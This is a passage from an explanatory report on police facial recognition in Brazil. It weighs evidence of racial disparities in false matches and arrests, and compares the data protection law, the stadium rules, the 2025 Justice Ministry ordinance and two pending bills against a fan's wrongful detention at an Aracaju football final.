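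More recent evidence reveals little about Brazil. Nunes told the Chamber of Deputies in September 2025 that studies from that year still found bias despite technical progress, but he doesn't name them in his slides. Ferreira and colleagues note that NTechLab, the Russian company that supplies Rio's Military Police, ranked 19th in a 2025 NIST report covering about 400 companies. The ranking doesn't measure how the product performs with Rio's cameras, police photographs and 77% threshold. The company advertises 99% accuracy on its website, but one in five people whom officers stopped in central Rio was the wrong person. Neither Nunes nor Ferreira and colleagues cite a test comparing error rates by race for any system that Brazilian police use.

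São Paulo's reports do not reliably show the race of the people who were falsely matched. They record a colour for only 23 of the 59 false matches, and 15 of those are Black or brown. The colour comes from the arrest warrant, so it may describe the fugitive rather than the person the guards took to the station. The city's security secretary, Orlando Morando, told AFP that "we do not arrest people based on color". His statement responds to an accusation about officers' motives but does not address whether the software errs equally across racial groups.

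The best-known Brazilian figure comes from 151 arrests made with facial recognition, which the Rede de Observatórios de Segurança, a network of research centres, found in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba between March and October 2019. Where the network had information on race or a picture of the person, 90.5% were Black, Brasil de Fato reports. CESeC counted 184 arrests in the whole of 2019, and the share of Black people was again above 90%, according to Rápido no Ar.

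Brazilian researchers usually count as Black people who identify as *preto* (black) or *pardo* (brown). By that definition, Bahia's population was about 80% Black in the 2022 census, Paraíba's 64%, Rio's 58% and Santa Catarina's 23%. Even if every arrest had been in Bahia, 90.5% would exceed the Black share of the population. Missing cases could explain some of the gap, since the researchers relied on published information, and they sometimes judged race from a photograph. Most of the 151 people arrested were presumably the people the police wanted, so the figure is evidence of who is jailed through the technology but doesn't show how often the software mistakes Black people for someone else.

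The warrant list is the most likely explanation for much of the imbalance. Nunes told Tajra that most people on it are Black, which he attributes to how Brazil's criminal justice system works. He gave no percentage, and about half of the warrants behind São Paulo's arrests don't record the person's colour, so the list can't be compared precisely with the 90.5% figure. Arrests would reflect the list's imbalance even if the software were perfectly accurate. Any errors would also fall disproportionately on innocent Black people, because a young Black man is more likely to resemble someone on a list that includes many young Black men.

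The evidence on camera placement is mixed. AFP reports that most Smart Sampa arrests were in outlying neighbourhoods and that many of those detained were migrants from poorer regions. Yet the west of São Paulo, which includes some of the city's wealthiest districts, has the most cameras, and the two police stations that received the most arrested people in the second report are close to the centre. Half of the 40,000 cameras are private ones, connected voluntarily at businesses, apartment buildings and homes. Working out who is most exposed would require counts of the people passing each camera.

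Miguel cites research by the Instituto de Defesa do Direito de Defesa, a legal rights group, which found that police are up to four times as likely to stop Black people as white people. That finding concerns policing in general. None of the published counts records whether officers searched or handcuffed someone before checking a document, so nobody can compare how officers treat Black and white people after an alert. The rough handling of Santos and Bastos fits the wider pattern, but there is no comparable group of white people stopped in error.

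Rio's police may already hold data that could help answer this question. The database behind the officers' study lists each alert's outcome, the person's gender and, it seems, their race as judged by someone else. Ferreira and colleagues don't break down their 106 false matches by race. Comparing the share of Black people among those 106 with their share of the people walking past the cameras would show whether the mistakes in central Rio disproportionately affected Black people, but not whether the software or the watchlist caused any disparity.

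## What Brazilian rules require, and what the proposals would change

In April 2024, no federal law specified when Brazilian police could scan a crowd for fugitives, how close a match had to be, or what officers had to check before detaining someone. That still appears to be true in December 2026. Two bills on the subject have each passed one house of Congress, and in 2025 the Justice Ministry issued an ordinance that applies to state police only in some cases. Most of these texts would have permitted the kind of scan that led officers to Bastos.

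### The gap in the data protection law

The LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, classifies biometric data as sensitive, which normally makes it subject to the law's strictest rules. Article 4 exempts data processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation. It leaves these to a separate law, which must require proportionate and strictly necessary measures and respect due process. A commission of jurists gave the Chamber of Deputies a draft in November 2020, but Congress does not seem to have passed such a law since. In May 2025 the Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC were still asking for a specific national law, O Jacaré reports.

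Because of the exemption, different rules can apply to the same image of a fan's face. A club that compares a fan at the gate with the photograph on his ticket account must follow the LGPD. If the police then compare that image with open warrants, most of the law does not apply to that comparison. Even then, a private company may process data for public security only under the supervision of a public body, which must inform the national data protection authority, the ANPD.

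The ANPD has little power over police use of facial recognition. Its staff concluded in 2023 that article 4 of the LGPD allows it to issue technical opinions and recommendations where the law does not apply, according to a technical note by ANPD (2025). The National Human Rights Council (CNDH) also points out in *Resolução 17* that the ANPD's own rules on penalties exclude simple and daily fines against public bodies. Extending the LGPD to the police would therefore not, by itself, allow the ANPD to fine a state for breaking it.

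The LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, probably wouldn't have kept officers away from Bastos. It sets no similarity threshold for matches and doesn't regulate how officers approach someone in a stadium. It does require accurate data and forbid discriminatory uses, so he could have asked afterward which photograph the system had paired with his and demanded a correction.

### Stadium rules

The General Sports Law of June 2023 is the closest Brazil has to a national requirement to scan football fans. Article 148 requires stadiums that hold more than 20,000 people to film their turnstiles, identify spectators biometrically and run a control room that can monitor the crowd. Fingerprint readers would meet the biometric requirement, but clubs have mostly chosen facial recognition. The article regulates entry and does not require clubs to look for fugitives.

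The law did not apply to the Aracaju final, where Sergipe chose to use facial recognition. The Lourival Baptista stadium holds about 15,600 people, well below the law's capacity threshold, and even large stadiums had two years to comply.

In 2023 the Brazilian football confederation and the Justice Ministry signed a separate cooperation agreement as part of a project called Estádio Seguro ("safe stadium"). The ANPD note describes facial recognition in the project as a way to check, for example, whether someone buying a football ticket has an open arrest warrant.

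The risk to a person like Bastos depends on whether the police run that check by name or by face. A ticket sale can already supply the buyer's name and taxpayer number, which the police can compare with the warrant database without relying on anyone's appearance. Bastos would have passed that check, barring an error in the records. A false match becomes possible only if the police compare the buyer's face with a watchlist. A check by name would miss a fugitive who used someone else's ticket, but biometric entry is supposed to prevent that. Where the turnstile has already confirmed each person's identity, the police have a weaker case for also scanning the stands.

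Article 158 of the sports law makes biometric registration a condition of entry for spectators over 16. The law gives less support to clubs that also register younger children's faces, and critics say this conflicts with the LGPD, which requires any use of children's data to serve their best interests.

### The Justice Ministry's ordinance of 2025

The most detailed federal rules now in force came fourteen months after Bastos's detention. Article 11 of Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Portaria MJSP nº 961, de 24 de junho de 2025* (2025) forbids the police to use AI for real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, except for:

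- gathering evidence in a criminal inquiry or trial, if a judge has authorised it beforehand, there are reasonable signs that the suspect took part, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
- searching for crime victims or missing people, or responding to a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
- catching someone in the act of a crime that carries a maximum sentence of more than two years, with immediate notice to a judge;
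- recapturing defendants or prisoners who have escaped;
- serving arrest warrants, and enforcing court orders that bar a person from certain places.

Brazilian police mainly use these cameras to serve arrest warrants, so the ban does not change their ordinary practice. The exception for warrants has none of the strict conditions that apply to gathering evidence. It requires no new authorisation from a judge and no minimum seriousness of offence, so it covers warrants for unpaid child support as well as for murder. The system flagged Bastos as a fugitive, so the scan falls within the permitted purposes.

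Another paragraph requires a formal justification and a prior study of the harm the software's conclusions could cause for AI uses outside the five cases. It probably refers to other kinds of AI, such as software that searches recorded video, but its wording would also allow a police force to read it as a way around the ban.

Whether these rules bind a state's Military Police depends first on federal funding. The ordinance applies directly to federal bodies such as the Federal Police and the Federal Highway Police. State and municipal forces must follow it in projects that use the National Public Security Fund or the National Penitentiary Fund to buy technology, including through transfers and donations. State police answer to their governors, so the minister has little power to command them but can attach conditions to federal money. These conditions could cover a good deal of equipment,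 because the ministry opened the security fund to facial recognition projects in 2019. The funding source for the system at the Aracaju stadium does not appear to be public.

A second doubt is whether the ordinance covers a Military Police patrol serving a warrant at a football match. The ordinance applies to criminal investigation and intelligence, and it defines investigation as the work of bodies with judicial police functions, which in the states means the Civil Police. The patrol does not clearly fit that definition. The definition of intelligence is much wider and includes identifying threats to prevent and suppress crime. The ordinance also contains an exception for warrants, which the ministry probably would not have written if it thought such operations were outside the ordinance's scope. Still, a state could argue that the ordinance does not cover them. *A Portaria MJSP 961/2025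 e os limites constitucionais* (2025), an article in the bulletin of the criminal law institute IBCCRIM, examines how far the bans bind states and municipalities, especially when they spend federal funds.

Article 10 requires the officers who apply the system to review the software's result where there is a risk to fundamental rights, as there surely is in an armed stop. But it does not specify when the review must happen, who counts as having applied the system, or what the reviewer must look at. An operator's glance at two photographs might satisfy it, and so might checking an identity card in a back room. The officers in Aracaju did eventually compare Bastos's documents with the alert, so they could have claimed to comply.

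The other safeguards mostly protect the computer system. Police must log each user's name, taxpayer number and network address, along with the time and nature of the operation, and only authorities with legal powers of oversight may see the logs. The periodic audits cover information security. No rule requires police forces to count or publish their false matches. If someone investigated a bad alert, the logs could help identify who accepted it, which would have been useful after Thaís Santos's two stops in November 2023.

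### The AI bill

Bill 2338 of 2023 would regulate artificial intelligence in general and sort systems by risk, an approach that Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* traces to the European Union's AI Act. Its rules on police cameras have become looser since the first draft. The original allowed continuous remote identification in public places only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it for an individual criminal case. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 bans real-time identification but lists exceptions, which the ministry later followed closely in its ordinance.

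| Condition | Original bill, 2023 | Senate version, December 2024 | Ordinance 961, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific federal law needed first | Yes | No | No |
| Judge's prior authorisation | For every use | For gathering evidence | For gathering evidence |
| Serving arrest warrants | Not a separate exception | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recapturing people who have escaped | Not a separate exception | Allowed | Allowed |
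| Review by the responsible official | Before any action against the person | Required | Required where rights are at risk |

If the original text had been law in April 2024, the scan at the Aracaju final would have been illegal because the specific federal law it required did not exist. The bill would have worked as a moratorium until Congress passed one. Even with such a law, police would have needed a judge's approval tied to a particular prosecution, which is hard to reconcile with comparing a whole crowd against a whole watchlist. The requirement to review a match before taking any action would have applied while the officers were still deciding whether to remove Bastos from his seat.

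Unlike the original, the Senate version would allow the alert about Bastos, because its exceptions permit recapturing fugitives and serving warrants, and the alert concerned a supposed fugitive. The change also affects who ends up on the watchlist. Under the original, police could have used the cameras to pursue crimes with a maximum prison sentence above two years, to look for victims and missing people, or to catch someone in the act. None of these purposes covers unpaid child support, the reason for most of the facial recognition arrests in central Rio, but the Senate version would let those arrests continue.

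An arrest warrant covers only the person it names. To find that person, the system has to measure the faces of thousands of others, including Bastos, and no judge has considered whether the search is worth the risk to them. Supporters of the warrant exception reasonably argue that a judge has already examined each case and ordered an arrest, so a second authorisation looks like paperwork that gives a fugitive time to leave.

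The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on the bill in April 2025. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), published on 18 December, records that several civil society groups opposed a proposal by the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to further loosen the bill's rules on facial recognition in public spaces. The bill must pass the Chamber to become law, and if the deputies amend it, the Senate must consider the changes.

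### A rival bill on cameras

A narrower bill has moved faster. Bill 1828 of 2023, by the deputy Rodrigo Gambale, originally only authorised facial recognition cameras in railway and bus stations, inside trains, on public streets and in government offices, according to an agenda published by Câmara dos Deputados (2026). *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2026), a news item from July, reports that the rapporteur, Isnaldo Bulhões Jr., kept the authorisation in his rewritten version but added provisions on human intervention, transparency and data security, and a ban on mass surveillance. His version also allowed public bodies and transport companies to make agreements to connect their systems.

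The Chamber then sent the bill to the Senate, which registered it on 1 September 2026. The bill was awaiting referral at that point, according to the Senate's official file, *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2026). Its official summary now refers to general rules for facial recognition and other automated biometric identification by public bodies and operators of essential public services. The bill could therefore fill part of the gap that the LGPD left, although deputies may have changed Bulhões's July text before they approved it.

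It is unclear whether the bill's ban on mass surveillance would have protected Bastos. A system that measures every face in a stand is mass surveillance in the ordinary sense, but the July text expressly allowed facial recognition on public streets and station platforms, where cameras also measure everyone who passes. Unless the bill defines mass surveillance more narrowly, the ban and the permission contradict each other, and a court would have to choose between them. It is also uncertain whether a state-owned stadium such as Aracaju's would count as one of the public buildings where the bill permits cameras.

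Bulhões's version set stricter limits on searches for missing people than those the Chamber's news service reports for fugitives. A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or an authority, last for a fixed period and be open to audit. If similar limits applied to fugitives, police could search only for particular people at particular times, instead of continuously checking for matches with every open warrant. That might have spared Bastos, unless police were looking that day for the person he resembled.

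### Ban, strict conditions or human checks

The campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights") wants Brazil to ban facial recognition in public security altogether. It works alongside the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. In 2024 the coalition called the AI bill a good guide for regulation but wanted it to ban police facial recognition, Biometric Update reported. Transparência Brasil says looser rules would be unconstitutional and violate fundamental rights.

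Errors are only part of the case for a ban. Police have to scan everyone to find a few people, and more accurate software would also make it easier to follow innocent people's movements. The campaign can also argue that new conditions on the technology's use are unlikely to hold, because earlier ones did not. The review that Sergipe's Military Police promised in 2023 did not keep officers from detaining Bastos. In Congress, a proposed requirement for a judge's approval gave way within about a year and a half to an exception for every arrest warrant.

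A ban would have prevented this stop, because the alert sent officers to Bastos. But police would also miss fugitives they would not otherwise find. A few of them are wanted for murder, and their victims' families could fairly object to a ban. Police would also still stop people on instinct, a practice with its own record of racial bias. A ban limited to real-time scanning, like the one in the Senate bill without its exceptions, would still let investigators run old photographs through the software.

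In a study covered by O Jacaré, the Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC recommend strict conditions for facial recognition: a specific national law, standard protocols, regular independent audits, more transparency, judicial authorisation and time limits on storing biometric data. CESeC opposes the technology, so its support for these conditions is better read as setting a minimum for systems already running than as an endorsement.

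These measures would have helped Bastos to different degrees. A storage limit would not have helped him, because the mistake happened during live scanning, though it would reduce the data police keep about everyone else. An independent audit after the November errors might have found that the match threshold was too low or that a step was missing between the alert and sending the patrol, and an auditor with the power to suspend the system could have acted before the April final. The effect of judicial authorisation would have depended on what the judge had to approve. General permission to scan the crowd would have changed nothing, while approval to search for one named fugitive would have reduced the watchlist to a single face. A protocol requiring an identity check before any search would have spared Bastos the search, but police would still have approached him in front of other fans.

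State security departments defend the continued use of facial recognition as long as people check the matches. Their best argument is that the software only suggests a match and an officer makes the decision. They can add that checking documents quickly clears most innocent people. On this view, Bastos's case is mildly reassuring because people noticed the software's error and he did not go to jail.

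But the officers checked his documents only after they had removed, searched and questioned him, when the check could shorten his detention but not prevent it. In a department's statement, "verification" can mean either a check officers make to decide whether to use force or a later check that ends a mistaken use of it. The later check does not limit the number of wrongful detentions. The public text of Bahia's Ordinance 291, the state's December 2024 rule on handling alerts, does not specify the order of these steps, and neither does the federal ordinance.

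An alert also weakens the check it is supposed to trigger, because officers arrive believing that a system has already identified the person. Someone who protests that he has done nothing behaves much as a fugitive might. For the check to work, officers need a reason to doubt the alert, such as knowing how often earlier ones were wrong.

Article 244 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which already bound Sergipe's police in April 2024, allows officers to search a person without a warrant during an arrest, or when they have well-founded suspicion that the person is carrying a prohibited weapon or evidence of a crime. In 2022 the Superior Court of Justice, ruling on a case from Bahia, held that this suspicion needs an objective and concrete basis and that an officer's intuition isn't enough. Police could argue that a match with a wanted man supplies that basis, or that they were already making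 an arrest. A defence lawyer could answer that a similarity score is evidence of who someone is, not of what he is carrying. If courts accepted the lawyer's argument, officers acting only on an alert would have to establish a person's identity before searching him, even if Congress passed neither bill.
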